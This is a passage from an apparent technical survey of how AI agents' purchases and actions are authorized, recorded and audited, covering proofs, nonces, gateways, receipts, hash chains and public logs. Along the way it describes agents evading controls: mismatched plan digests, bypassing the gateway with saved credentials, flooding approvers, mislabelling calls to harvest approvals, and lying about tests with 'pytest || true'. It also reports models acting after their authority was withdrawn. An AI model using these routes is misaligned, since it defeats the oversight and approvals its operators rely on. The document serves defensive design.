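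As written, these conditions do not restrict where the ceiling comes from. The agent supplies the attributes, so it could enter a ceiling of $1 million and truthfully prove that $5,000 is below it. To prevent this, the policy would have to require attributes that the manufacturer had approved.

Checking the manufacturer's signature inside the proof would take a lot of computation. A proof system works with a circuit, a list of equations, or constraints, that the witness must satisfy. *ZK-ACE* (2026), a design for authorizing blockchain transactions, puts the figure for checking one ECDSA signature at about 1.5 million constraints. The circuit would be much smaller if the manufacturer signed a commitment to the ceiling. The seller could check that signature outside the proof, and the circuit would only have to open the commitment, which takes about 240 constraints with Poseidon, a hash function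 designed for such circuits.

If the manufacturer runs the software that checks the evidence, it already knows the ceiling and can use plain signatures. The extra work makes sense when a seller or another outsider checks the evidence.

### What an attacker would have to do

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández describe security as a game that an attacker wins by producing a statement and a proof that verifies even though no witness satisfies the four conditions. The design is secure if every attacker with realistic computing power has a negligible chance of winning.

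This definition is weaker than it looks because digests are not unique. If orders can contain enough free text, the digest of a forbidden $5,000 order almost certainly also belongs to some permitted order. Nobody could find that permitted order, but it exists, and so does a witness. An attacker who got the $5,000 order approved would therefore not win the game.

The argument holds if the proof system has a stronger property, knowledge soundness, which the paper relies on. Knowledge soundness means that anyone who can produce a valid proof must know a witness, in the sense that the witness could be extracted from the program that made the proof. If an agent produced a valid proof for its forbidden $5,000 order, the extracted witness would contain a permitted order with the same digest. The two orders would then be a collision, which nobody can feasibly find.

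The paper also requires that a proof made for one agent, request, policy or context fail if someone changes that field in the statement. For this, it relies on the soundness of the proof system, the binding property of *id* and collision resistance, and leaves the full mathematical reductions to future work. Those reductions will also need to cover attackers who have seen other people's valid proofs, which ordinary knowledge soundness does not. A seller may have seen hundreds from the purchasing agent and could try to turn one into a proof of a different statement.

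### What fits into 531 constraints

The prototype uses Groth16, a proof system with very short proofs. Groth16 needs a separate setup for each circuit, and anyone who kept the secret numbers from that setup could forge proofs. The prototype's public statement has only four of the six fields:

*x* = (*id*, *hplan*, *n*, *t*)

It has no context digest. The policy is part of the circuit, so changing the rules requires a new circuit and a new setup. If the gateway, the software that checks the proofs, kept using the old verification key, it would still accept proofs made under the old rules.

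The value *hplan* is the SHA-256 digest of the plan. According to the paper, one of the conditions in the proof is that hashing the plan produces this digest, but the reported circuit is too small to compute SHA-256. It has 531 constraints, while hashing a single 64-byte block takes about 27,500. The salted sensor plan is 154 bytes long and would need three blocks, or about 83,000 constraints. The circuit also has too few wires, which carry the values inside it. A block and its digest consist of 768 bits, each of which would need its own wire, and the circuit has 537.

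The agent's software must therefore compute the digest outside the circuit and pass it in. The circuit's five outputs also fit this explanation, since they would match the identifier, the nonce, the time and the two halves of a digest too long for a single value. The constraint count fits too, because computing *id* with Poseidon takes about 240 constraints, which leaves around 290 for the policy.

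The proof is still valid for only one digest, but it does not show that the agent knew a plan with that digest, or that the figures checked against the policy came from the plan. The purchasing agent could enter a price of $1,840 into the circuit together with the digest of a plan to spend $5,000. Because $1,840 is below the ceiling, the proof would verify. When the agent later revealed the $5,000 plan, its digest would match the approved one.

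The paper's tests would not catch an agent that combines the digest of one plan with the figures of another. The seven tests cover only a valid request, a wrong secret, a substituted identifier, an altered digest, attributes that break the policy, a reused nonce and tampering with the public values.

The gateway could request the plan, hash it and check the price itself, but the plan would no longer be private. Alternatively, the circuit could compute the digest. With Poseidon, hashing the five fields of the sensor plan would take only a few hundred constraints, but other companies' software would also have to use Poseidon. A July 2026 draft standard from Ethereum Improvement Proposals uses two hash functions for this reason. It identifies the action with Ethereum's usual hash function, so that the program carrying out the action can recompute the digest, and uses Poseidon for values needed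 only for the proof.

The prototype's timings are also hard to extrapolate to a larger circuit. Preparing the witness added an average of 0.06 seconds to the proof time over 20 runs. Verification took 0.31 seconds, probably mostly to start the program, since Groth16 verification itself usually takes a millisecond or two. With 83,000 constraints, verification would stay fast, but generating the proof would take longer.

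### Remembering what was already used

A proof that is valid once is valid every time. The verifier runs the same calculation on the same numbers and gets the same answer, so it cannot recognize a second presentation unless it has stored something about the first. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández therefore make acceptance depend on two checks:

Accept(*x*, π) = Verify(*x*, π) and Fresh(*n*, *t*)

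The gateway treats a request as fresh if *n* is not in its list of used nonces and *t* lies within a permitted period. After accepting a request, it adds *n* to the list. This works only because the proof covers *n* and *t*. Otherwise, the seller could attach a new nonce to the old proof.

Checking the nonce catches repeats that would be missed by comparing stored digests of signatures or proofs, because anyone can change the bytes of either without invalidating it. If (*r*, *s*) is a valid ECDSA signature, so is (*r*, *q* − *s*), where *q* is the fixed prime from the signing formula. A Groth16 proof consists of three points, and multiplying the first by a number and dividing the second by the same number gives another valid proof. Both changes produce a new digest but leave the nonce the same.

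The gateway can delete a nonce once its permitted period has passed, so the list does not have to grow forever. At 100 requests a second and a permitted period of five minutes, the gateway has to store 30,000 nonces, which take up less than a megabyte if each is 32 bytes long.

Keeping the list consistent is harder. If a gateway runs on two servers, two copies of an order may arrive at the same moment, and each server may find the nonce unused. The servers therefore need a shared list, and they must check for the nonce and add it in a single step. Restoring the list from an old backup would make recently used orders valid again.

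Honest agents also repeat requests. If the connection breaks after the purchasing agent sends its order, the agent does not know whether it arrived. Sending a new order with a new nonce could buy the sensors twice, for a total of 80. If the agent sends the same order again, a simple gateway rejects it, and the agent still does not know whether the first one went through. A better gateway stores its answer with the nonce and repeats that answer without placing the order again.

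All of this requires trust in whoever keeps the list. A dishonest gateway could delete nonces or ignore the proofs, and Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández exclude a compromised gateway from their analysis. The Ethereum draft lets a program on the blockchain check the proofs. Each proof includes a nullifier, a value that is the same whenever someone uses the same permission, so the program can reject repeated uses. The manufacturer then has to trust the blockchain instead of one company's database.

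### The approved request and the one that runs

Even with all six fields, a complete circuit and an honest gateway, the evidence describes only the request that the gateway approved. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández consider this the central limit of their approach:

Verify(*x*, π) = 1 does not imply *executed request* = *approved request*

The agent makes the proof before the order runs, so the circuit cannot account for anything that happens later. For example, if the manufacturer removes the seller from its approved list five minutes after the check, the proof remains valid even though the gateway would no longer approve the order.

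Using fewer proofs makes this problem worse. An agent can save time by proving once that its whole plan is permitted, instead of proving each step separately, but every step then relies on a check that may be hours old.

Suppose the gateway receives an order for 40 of model A, verifies the proof, finds the nonce unused and approves the order. A faulty program then changes model A to model B while converting the order to the seller's format. The seller ships 40 of model B, and the proof still passes verification.

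## Making sure the approved request is the one that runs

Security engineers call the switch from model A to model B after approval a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because something changes after the software checks it and before the software uses it. Preventing this requires execution binding, which means that the action carried out is the one the evidence describes. Sometimes the order itself changes, as here, and sometimes the order stays the same but the facts behind its approval change, for example when the seller raises the price.

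Both problems occur in deployed products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In twelve, the product did something the approval did not cover, although nothing had changed since the approval. One coding tool, for example, showed the user a command but hid its arguments. In the other five, the product kept relying on an approval after something had changed. For example, a user approved running a script, and the product still ran it after someone had rewritten it. Thirteen of the advisories concern a single product, so they do not show how common such flaws are.

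In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested software frameworks for building agents. In four of the eight cases they could measure, someone could change the action after it was approved and before it ran. Two of these frameworks, LangGraph and Agno, pause for approval and then execute whatever arguments are in the saved state when they resume.

Lilienthal and Hong's *Mind the Gap* (2025) was the first study of this flaw in agents built on language models. Its remedies included rewriting prompts and monitoring data for changes, but together they only reduced the share of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%. Most later designs put the check in the software that carries out the action.

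### Where to compare the order with the approval

A gateway can prevent a substitution by sending the approved order itself. It then acts as an enforcement point, a component that checks the evidence and alone holds the credentials needed to act, such as the password for the manufacturer's account with the seller. In the design by Kodathala and colleagues, the purchase would take four steps:

1. The agent sends its proposed order to the gateway.
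2. The gateway puts the order into canonical form, computes the digest and stores the order.
3. A manager sees the order on a phone and approves it, and the phone signs a value that contains the digest.
4. The agent asks the gateway to proceed, and the gateway sends the stored order.

If the agent submits an order for model B in the last step, the order's digest does not match that of the approved request, and the gateway refuses it. The manufacturer has to trust the gateway, but not the agent or the framework it runs in.

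The stored order must already be in the seller's format. Otherwise, a faulty program could change which model is ordered while converting the order after approval. The manager must also see the order itself rather than the agent's description of it. Kodathala and colleagues showed 23 malicious requests to 15 language models acting as approvers. The models refused 30% of them when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw a card that the gateway generated from the request. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text.

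The gateway must also avoid sending an order twice. *HGC* (2026), a design for companies that switch between agent providers, separates approval from sending. Approval creates a right to send one particular request at most once. Just before sending, the gateway checks the authority and the approval again, then irreversibly uses up the right. If it crashes between using up the right and sending, the order for the sensors is lost, but it cannot be sent twice. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, also keeps an approval used up even if the action fails.

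Alternatively, the seller can make the comparison. The gateway signs a short-lived token that contains the digest of the approved order, the intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique number. The seller hashes the order it received and refuses it if the result differs from the digest in the token. This catches any change made between approval and receipt, including one made after the order left the gateway.

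Both sides must encode the order identically. Kodathala and colleagues found that a Microsoft toolkit writes decimal numbers the way Python does. Software written in another programming language would compute a different digest for three of their five sample numbers. This mismatch would make a seller refuse a valid order, not accept a wrong one.

With this remedy, the manufacturer has to trust the seller to make the comparison, and the seller has to trust the gateway's key. If the seller skips the comparison and ships model B, it will have a token for model A but none for the order it filled. A nonce cannot replace the comparison because, as *AID-Guard* (2026) points out, preventing repeats does not stop someone from altering the request before it first arrives.

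European payment rules already require a narrower check. The code a customer uses to approve a remote payment must depend on the amount and the payee, so changing either invalidates the code. This check would not have helped the manufacturer, because both models have the same seller and price.

The third option is to let the order go through and check the records afterwards. The manufacturer could hash the order in the seller's signed acknowledgment and compare the result with the approved digest. If they differ, it might still be able to cancel the shipment within minutes of the order, but by Friday it could only return the sensors and ask for a refund.

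This comparison requires trusting whoever wrote the record of what ran. In the system that *Right to History* describes, the agent carries out the action and reports the result itself. The system's software checks the format of the report, but not whether the content it refers to exists, so an agent that had ordered model B could report an order for model A. The seller's acknowledgment is better evidence because the agent cannot forge the seller's signature.

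### When the facts change instead of the order

Comparing digests does not help if the order is intact but no longer permitted, for example because the manufacturer has since removed the seller from its approved list. A second check just before sending would catch this, but it would miss a change made just after it. Santos-Grueiro tested this case by withdrawing an approval immediately after a successful second check, and the unauthorized change went through in all 15 runs.

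The solution is for the service that records the order to check the approval in the same indivisible step, so that nobody can withdraw the approval in between. This is simple if one database holds both the approval and the order, but a seller cannot lock the manufacturer's database. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service therefore issues a reservation, which is a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact order. The seller uses up the reservation in the same step that records the order. The drawback is that a withdrawal may come too late. If a reservation lasts ten seconds and the manager withdraws the approval after three, the seller can still accept the order in the remaining seven.

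Agents do not reliably notice such changes. Santos-Grueiro instructed five models to act only while their approval and its conditions still held, then changed the approval or one of its conditions during the task. Without a notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. With a notice, these numbers fell to one and zero. A notice cannot help if the change comes after the agent last checks, so the service still has to check the approval and its conditions.

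He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, extend the check to everything the agent relied on. They distinguish four kinds of input:

- Data, such as how much of the monthly parts budget the manufacturer has spent.
- Evidence, such as the controller specifications used for the compatibility check.
- Policy, such as the list of approved sellers.
- Authority, such as the manager's approval.

A matching digest is not enough for evidence, because it shows that the specifications are the same document but not that the controller's maker still considers them current. For this reason, He and Yu separately record which version was in force.

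The gate first locks the local data and obtains promises from outside services to keep their values fixed until the database has stored the order. It then applies one of two rules. The strict rule admits the order only if every input the agent saw is unchanged. The compatible rule allows inputs to have changed, but admits the order only if it is valid under all the current values together.

Software needs to check the current values together, because two changes that are each acceptable alone can put an order over budget when combined. Suppose the manufacturer has a monthly parts budget of $5,000 and had spent $2,000 when the agent planned the $1,840 order. If spending rises to $3,000, the order still fits, because the total would be $4,840. If the budget falls to $4,000 instead, the order also fits, because the total would be $3,840. If both happen, the total of $4,840 exceeds the $4,000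 budget. Software that checked each change against the old value of the other would miss this.

He and Yu ran 28 test scenarios 100 times each and report that their prototype handled all of them correctly, but one result contradicts this. In that scenario, an order for 60 units is checked after existing exposure has risen to 45 and the cap has fallen to 80. The total would be 105, so the gate should refuse the order, and the paper earlier describes this combination as invalid. But the results table lists the order as admitted under the compatible rule in every run, with the justification "60 + 45 ≤ 80". Either the table contains the wrong numbers or the prototype repeatedly approved an order above its limit.

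The checks added 3.22 milliseconds on average. When inputs changed in 20% of transactions, the strict rule let 80.1% of all transactions through, and the compatible rule let 92.8% through. The compatible rule is therefore more useful when inputs change often, but it depends on programmers writing the joint check correctly.

Checks of this kind can also block harmless orders. If the seller corrects a typing error in its product description, the version number changes but the purchase is just as sensible as before. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) discusses designs that distinguish a change of version from a change that affects the decision. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, a counter for the whole service blocked nine harmless cases, while checking only the facts relevant to each action let all nine through.

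### Proof of Execution

An auditor who was not present needs evidence that the gateway actually made its checks. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, describe a run of an agent as three linked parts:

*x* = (*C*, *T*, *R*)

The contract *C* contains the principal, the permitted actions, the policy and the period of validity. The event stream *T* is a signed history in which each event includes the digest of the one before. The replay context *R* contains what someone would need to run through the process again, such as software versions and the answers the agent received from outside. A program called the validator accepts the run if all three parts are well formed and satisfy five rules, which the paper calls invariants:

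| Invariant | What the validator checks | What would fail in the sensor purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized start | The gateway approved the run under a contract in force at the time | The run starts on Saturday, after the contract has expired |
| Approved actions | Every action with an outside effect points to an earlier approval whose scope covers it | The agent uses permission to order sensors for an order of laptops |
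| No effect after refusal | No recorded effect follows from a refused request | The gateway refuses a $2,500 order, but the history contains the purchase |
| Intact history | Signatures, digests and sequence numbers fit together | Someone deletes the order for model B from the history |
| Matching inputs | The inputs in *R* match the digest stored with each event | Someone replaces the seller's original quote in *R* |

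As written, these invariants might not catch an order for the wrong sensors. The second invariant compares the type of action with the approved scope, and "order sensors" covers both models. Each event contains a digest of its input, but no invariant compares that digest with the digest of an approved order. Two orders could also point to the same approval. The gateway would have to approve one exact order at a time and accept each approval only once.

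The paper's main result limits an attacker's chance of getting the validator to accept a run that broke one of the system's guarantees. The attacker may control the planner, the part of the agent that proposes actions, and may try to bypass the gateway or alter the history. In simplified form, the bound is:

Pr[attacker succeeds] ≤ negl + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

The negligible term negl covers forged signatures and hash collisions. The three ε terms are the probabilities that an effect is missing from the history, that the agent used an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock ran backwards. Rhodes and Kang do not estimate these probabilities, which depend on how well a company runs its systems. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that an order is missing from the history, the bound cannot fall below 0.001, however strong the cryptography is. The result also assumes that there is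 a single gateway and that nobody has stolen its signing key or the recorder's.

If the purchasing agent had the password for the seller's website, it could order model B directly, and the history the validator checks would be intact but would not include that order. Rhodes and Kang therefore give the credentials only to a component called the effector, which must send an event to the recorder and wait for a signed acknowledgment before each action. If nobody else can act and the recorder's key is safe, every effect has an earlier entry in the history.

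But an order can appear in the history without ever reaching the seller, if the connection fails after the acknowledgment. For this reason, *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) separates four questions: whether an action is allowed to run, whether it ran, whether anyone observed the outcome, and whether that outcome is acceptable.

In a prototype on one computer, the whole procedure added about 2.7 milliseconds. This increased the running time by 65.9% for a single action that otherwise took 4.1 milliseconds, but by only 4.4% for a batch of 50 parallel actions. The validator rejected every injected attack. These attacks altered, deleted or reordered events, or recorded an action without a valid approval, and all of them left traces in the history. The tests did not cover an order placed with stolen credentials, which would leave no trace there.

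### One description for different runtimes

A manufacturer may use several agent products, each with its own runtime (the software that runs an agent and its tools). The same order might be a typed command in one, a call to a purchasing tool in another, and a step on a provider's server in a third. The bytes differ, so their digests won't match even though the order is the same.

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) puts each action into a common "envelope" that names the agent, the runtime, the permissions, the people responsible and the destination. Software adds to the record at five checkpoints: when it checks whether the action is allowed, opens the record, notes the agent's assumptions, waits for any required approval and stores the outcome. The "proof" is this collection of records with a digest, not a mathematical proof.

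The envelope also shows how much an approval could have prevented. Wang distinguishes four cases:

- The system could stop the action before it took effect.
- Another control system enforced the decision.
- The runtime acted without a firm stop for review.
- The record arrived only after the action had run or the agent had abandoned it.

An approval of the sensor order means much less in the last case, because this system could not have stopped the order.

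Wang tested the design on 24 cases, each replayed in four types of runtime, for a total of 96 runs. The system chose the expected response (allow, simulate first, ask for approval or block) in every run, while fixed rules did so in 58.3%. The cases are unpublished and come from the developer's own benchmark, so the perfect score mainly shows that the software follows its own categories. When Wang removed information about the destination and the accounts involved, accuracy fell to 87.5%. Only 51.6% of the expected runtime receipts were present, partly because some runtimes reported actions only after they happened.

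Describing actions in a common format also adds a program that has to be trustworthy, the adapter that translates each runtime's action into the envelope. Any detail the adapter leaves out, such as the model number, is missing from every later comparison.

### What a gateway cannot prevent

A gateway controls only the actions that pass through it. If an employee has saved the seller's password in a browser that the agent can use, the agent can place orders without going through the gateway. The manufacturer can remove the password, but it may not know of every copy. It is safer for the seller to reject any order that lacks a token from the gateway, because the password alone is then not enough to place an order.

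Someone who takes over the gateway can sign a token for any order. In the design by Kodathala and colleagues, the gateway does not have the phone's private key, so a seller that checked the phone's signature would reject an order the phone had not signed. But the phone displays a page from the gateway, not the value it signs, so a compromised gateway could display model A while the phone signs the digest of an order for model B. Hardware attestation can help others detect that someone has replaced the gateway's software.

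Even an honest gateway that holds the only credentials will carry out a bad order if a manager has approved it. A manager who faces too many requests may approve one without reading it properly. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who sometimes overlooked details, and had an agent flood the approver with requests. Even with limits on the number of requests, the attack succeeded 45% to 60% of the time.

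## Receipts, hash chains and public logs

A gateway's decision is useful in a dispute only if the manufacturer can prove it to someone who does not trust the gateway. Several recent proposals have the gateway sign a short record of each decision, called a receipt, that anyone with the gateway's public key can check.

Many of these proposals are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body that publishes internet standards. The three drafts discussed here are individual submissions, not standards, and they expire in early 2027 unless renewed. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) lists seven others with similar records. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) builds on RFC 9943, which the IETF published in June 2026. RFC 9943 describes SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust),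 an architecture in which a company signs a statement, and a transparency service logs it and returns a signed proof of the entry. SCITT calls that proof a "receipt", but in this section the word means the gateway's own record.

### One receipt, field by field

In the format of the third draft, by Farley, the receipt for the sensor order could look like this, with the long values shortened:

```
{"payload": {
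   "type": "protectmcp:decision",
   "issuer_id": "sb:issuer:7Gq2mXw9Rt4K",
   "tool_name": "place_order",
   "action_ref": "5d1c...",
   "payload_digest": {"hash": "e07b...", "size": 142},
   "policy_digest": "sha256:91ac...",
   "decision": "allow",
   "issued_at": "2026-12-09T14:05:00Z",
   "previousReceiptHash": "sha256:c4f0..."},
 "signature": {"alg": "EdDSA", "kid": "sb:issuer:7Gq2mXw9Rt4K", "sig": "8a3e..."}}
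```

| Field | What it contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| issuer_id | A name for the gateway's key | Whose key it is |
| action_ref | A digest of the agent's identifier, the type of action, the permissions it needs and the time | Which model, how many and at what price |
| payload_digest | A digest of the order itself (optional) | Whether this order went out |
| policy_digest | A digest of the rules in effect | What the rules are, unless the gateway publishes them |
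| decision | "allow", "deny", "rate_limit" or "require_approval" | Whether anything happened afterwards |
| issued_at | The time on the gateway's clock | Whether the clock was right |
| previousReceiptHash | A digest of the receipt before this one | Whether later receipts exist |
| signature | The gateway's signature over the payload | Whether the payload is true |

As with the manufacturer's key, the verifier has to get the gateway's public key from a reliable source, not from the receipt itself.

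The action digest covers so little that if the same agent requested model A and model B at the same moment, both orders would have the same action_ref. Only the optional payload_digest would show which sensor the gateway had approved. Toraman's format requires a digest of the action's parameters, but each company decides what to hash and how, so the manufacturer and the seller could not compare their digests.

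An "allow" receipt is evidence that an action was authorized, not that it was executed. Farley's design needs a second receipt, issued after the action, as evidence of execution. Toraman's format has a verdict called "EXECUTED", but it means only that the gateway dispatched or attempted the action.

### What a hash chain detects

Each receipt after the first contains the hash of the one before it:

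*p*ᵢ = SHA-256(JCS(*receipt*ᵢ₋₁))

Suppose the gateway signs four receipts, one each for the search for sellers, the $100 compatibility check, the order for model A and the change of that order to model B.

| What happens to the receipts | What a verifier finds |
|---|---|
| Someone without the key edits receipt 2 | Its signature fails, and the hash in receipt 3 no longer matches |
| Someone removes receipt 2 or swaps receipts 2 and 3 | The hashes no longer match |
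| Someone removes receipt 4 | Three receipts that all verify |
| The gateway edits receipt 2, then signs it and all later receipts again | Four receipts that all verify |
| The gateway shows the manufacturer one history and the seller another | Two chains that each verify |
| The gateway never records the change to model B | Three receipts that all verify |

The chain therefore protects the receipts from tampering by anyone without the key. The gateway itself can still rewrite them undetected until someone else holds a hash from the chain.

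Farley's draft hashes the canonical form of the previous receipt, including its signature. Sahu's, however, hashes the exact bytes, so changing a single space breaks the chain.

Valid links also do not show that the right party wrote every receipt. If the verifier also trusts a second agent's key, whoever holds that key could add receipts to the purchasing agent's chain in the purchasing agent's name, and all signatures and hashes would verify. Toraman therefore requires each agent to use one key identifier throughout a chain, so an agent that replaces its key has to start a new chain. The rule does not stop an attacker who adds receipts under a new agent's name.

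### Checkpoints, logs and witnesses

The manufacturer can notice that the last receipt is missing only if it knows how long the chain was. A checkpoint is a signed statement of the chain's length and its last hash. If the manufacturer holds a checkpoint for four receipts but receives only three, it knows one is missing. Farley warns that a checkpoint stored next to the receipts is of little use, because whoever deletes the receipts can delete it too. The checkpoint has to reach someone else before the dispute begins. Even then, receipts written after the latest checkpoint can disappear unnoticed.

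A gateway could hide deleted receipts by cutting its chain back to the length stated in an old checkpoint and presenting the two together. The chain would match the checkpoint, and the checkpoint's signature would be genuine, so the manufacturer has to insist on a recent checkpoint. A chain that has grown since the last checkpoint is not suspicious if the checkpoint's hash appears at the right position. Under Toraman's rules, a verifier that cannot authenticate a checkpoint must not use it as evidence of a missing tail. Otherwise, anyone could invent a checkpoint and use it to accuse the gateway of deleting receipts.

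The manufacturer can check a public log that the gateway does not control. The log's operator combines records from many companies in a Merkle tree and regularly signs a checkpoint containing the number of records and the tree's root. As with the steps of a plan, proofs are short. Showing that one record is among a million takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The operator can also prove that nobody has removed or changed old entries by showing that a later tree contains everything in an earlier one.

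However, proofs for three receipts do not show whether a fourth exists. To find out, the manufacturer would have to search the log for all the gateway's entries or require the gateway to register its own checkpoints there.

The log's operator could also show the manufacturer one tree and the seller another, which is called equivocation. Witnesses make this harder. A witness is an outside party that signs a log's checkpoint only if it is consistent with every checkpoint the witness has seen before (Ghosh 2026, *PCM*). If there are three witnesses and verifiers require only one signature, the operator can show one tree to the first witness and the other tree to the second, and both will sign honestly. If verifiers require two signatures, at least one witness would have to sign both trees, which an honest witness refuses to do. Toraman notes that a proof of registration from a transparency service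 does not by itself rule out equivocation for someone who checks it offline.

Receipts, hash chains and public logs can't reveal an order that nobody recorded in them. The seller's own records may be the only trace of such an order, unless the seller rejects orders without proof of a log entry, as it can reject those without a gateway's token.

### When the signer is not the agent

Hash chains and logs preserve false statements as well as true ones. If the checking agent signs "the sensors are compatible", its signature proves only that the agent made that statement. In Sahu's design, the enforcement point therefore signs the receipts instead of the agent doing so.

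Ghosh's PCM, short for Proof-Carrying Messages, applies the same idea to what agents tell each other. The protocol dates from October 2026. The agent holds no signing keys. A separate service, the signer, records the agent's tool calls in a log that the agent cannot write to. When the agent sends a message, it attaches the log records that support each claim, and the signer signs the whole message. The receiving agent's software then gives each claim one of three results:

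- **Proven:** A record made by someone other than the agent establishes the claim. The record may come from a service that ran the tool for the agent, a network monitor or a person who answered an approval request.
- **Unproven:** There is no evidence, the only evidence is the agent's own report, or the software cannot tell whether the evidence fits.
- **Failed:** The claim is malformed, the evidence does not verify, or the records do not support the claim.

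The rules also cover evidence that is genuine but worthless. An agent might claim that its software tests passed and cite a real record of the command "pytest || true". That command ends successfully whether or not the tests pass, so the claim fails.

In PCM, an agent can claim only that tests passed, that a person approved a call, that it reached a certain server or that it wrote a certain file. The checking agent could therefore prove that it wrote a particular compatibility report, but not that the report is right.

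Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages based on real tool runs, 712 of which were lies. PCM rejected 626 of the lies, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. It met two of the four targets Ghosh had set in advance: all 72 claims that rested only on the agent's own report came out as unproven, and two separately written verifiers agreed on every message. It missed the target of accepting no lies, and it proved 76 of 78 honest claims (97.4%), short of the 99% target. For the two honest claims it failed to prove, the agent had reached a web server, but the server returned "not found" and the log recorded an error.

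All ten accepted lies used outdated evidence. In five of them, the agent cited a test run that had passed, although the tests failed after a later change to the code. The checking agent could do the same. If it wrote "compatible" on Monday and "incompatible" on Tuesday, after receiving a corrected data sheet, it could still prove that it had written Monday's report. The receiver can reduce this risk by refusing old evidence, or by hashing the current file and comparing the result with the claim.

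The 1.4% acceptance rate is probably too favorable. In an earlier run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies. Ghosh then fixed flaws that the run had exposed and retested PCM on mostly the same messages. Ghosh also wrote both the benchmark and the reference implementation. The comparison with SCITT is still useful. A model of SCITT's checks, which Ghosh built from the specification, accepted 550 of the 712 lies, because a log entry shows that a record exists but not that it supports the claim.

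A PCM message with one claim is typically 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, about 7 to 13 times the size of the same message without proof. Checking a message takes about a millisecond. The sender may have to wait about a second for a checkpoint that covers the newest records.

### The signer is not the approver

A gateway's signature also does not show that a manager approved the order. Toraman's format has an optional field for an approver's name, but the gateway fills it in and the verifier does not authenticate it, so a receipt that names the purchasing manager proves only that the gateway entered that name.

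PCM requires three linked records for an approval: the person's answer, the request they answered and the tool call the request was about. An early draft required only the answer, which agents could exploit because they name their own calls. An agent could name a harmless file read "sensor-order-approved", get a manager to approve it, and then cite the approval as permission to buy.

Even a genuine approval may be for a different action from the one requested. In Ghosh's first test run, a receiver that relied on PCM's verdict accepted a $5 approval as support for a $50 request. Ghosh then added an option that makes the receiver's software compare the approval with the request. For a direct approval, the tool and all its arguments have to match, so approval for 40 units of model A would not support an order for model B. But the same approval would support two identical orders for model A unless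 each order had its own number.

The receiver still has to trust the signer to record the manager's answer truthfully. If the manager's phone signed the approval, as in the design by Kodathala and colleagues, that signer could not fake an approval.

### Checking the evidence months later

By the time a dispute begins, the agent provider may have shut down the relevant servers, or the other side may control them. Alshammari and Bahsi (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, therefore store the evidence for each message in a bundle that a reviewer can check offline. Their August 2026 study defines six properties:

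1. A signed checkpoint of the log covers the message.
2. The named sender signed the message.
3. The log only grew between two checkpoints.
4. A witness signed the checkpoint.
5. The sender had the delegated authority it needed, and any required earlier step took place.
6. The checkpoint appears in a saved journal of checkpoints.

The reviewer's policy determines which checks a bundle must pass, so acceptance means little to anyone who doesn't know the policy. When the policy omitted the delegation check, the software accepted all ten bundles in which the researchers had put a delegation for a different message.

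None of the six properties shows that the seller received the order, because a log entry can exist for a message that never arrived. The bundle needs a receipt signed by the seller to show that. Alshammari and Bahsi added such receipts in a later version of their prototype. Each receipt identifies the message, the receiver and the receiver's policy, and records that the receiver has admitted the message for processing.

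With all the original checks on, the software rejected all 17 attacks in the first set of tests. These attacks included changing a message after signing, replacing a hash in a log proof, widening a delegation and removing a required earlier message. Each attack damaged or removed something, so at least one check was bound to fail if the software worked properly.

Valid evidence used in the wrong place was more dangerous. The test workflow ended with an insurance claim that depended on an earlier medical result. The researchers left the claim unchanged but replaced that result with another genuine one from the same case and examination. An earlier version of the software accepted the substitute in all 50 trials. In the sensor purchase, the checking agent could exploit the same flaw if it ran the comparison twice, first with an outdated data sheet. Its invoice could refer to the second result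 while the bundle contained the first.

In the corrected version, the claim includes a signed reference to one result, with that result's hash, the key that signed it, its position in the log and the checkpoint. With this change, the software rejected all 200 bundles with a wrong result. The earlier version had accepted the same substitutions.

Checking an insurance claim took a median of 930 milliseconds, including the time to start the program, and 352 milliseconds without the journal check. The journal had 1,200 records with two signatures each, and the software read it twice, which required 4,800 signature checks. Checking a claim therefore takes longer as the journal grows. The bundles had median sizes of 4.6 to 6.9 kilobytes, depending on the type of message, and shared one journal of about 1.3 megabytes.

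The prototype does not demonstrate protection against a dishonest log operator. The log and the witness had separate keys, but the witness signed inside the logging process and did not check whether a new checkpoint extended the old ones. An operator with two versions of the log could have gotten the witness to sign both.

### Stolen keys and backdated receipts

Suppose someone steals the gateway's key on Thursday and signs a receipt, dated Wednesday, that approves an order for model B. The signature is valid. Farley suggests publishing a validity period for each key, but the thief can date the receipt within that period. Revoking the key from Thursday onwards has the same weakness.

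Farley treats every receipt signed with a stolen key as suspect. The manufacturer can clear those it can prove are older than the theft. A timestamping service can provide this proof by signing a digest together with the time, which shows that the data existed by then. A timestamp for the latest receipt also covers every earlier receipt in the chain. As an alternative, Farley's draft describes submitting receipts to Rekor, a public log run by the Sigstore project. If Rekor has an entry for the genuine order from Wednesday, the manufacturer can use it to prove that the order is older than the theft. The forged receipt has no such entry.

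The gateway could write a receipt, keep it for a month and only then have it timestamped, so a timestamp does not prove that a receipt is recent. The date on an ordinary checkpoint does not prove it either because, as Alshammari and Bahsi point out, the checkpoint's own signer supplies that date.

A later reviewer also needs to know which keys were valid at the time. Alshammari and Bahsi recommend keeping old public keys, their validity periods and a record of every replacement. Each revocation record should state who revoked the key, when the revocation took effect and when someone else may have had the key. The parties also have to keep the policy that applied and agree on what counts as proof of time. The prototype does not automate any of this.

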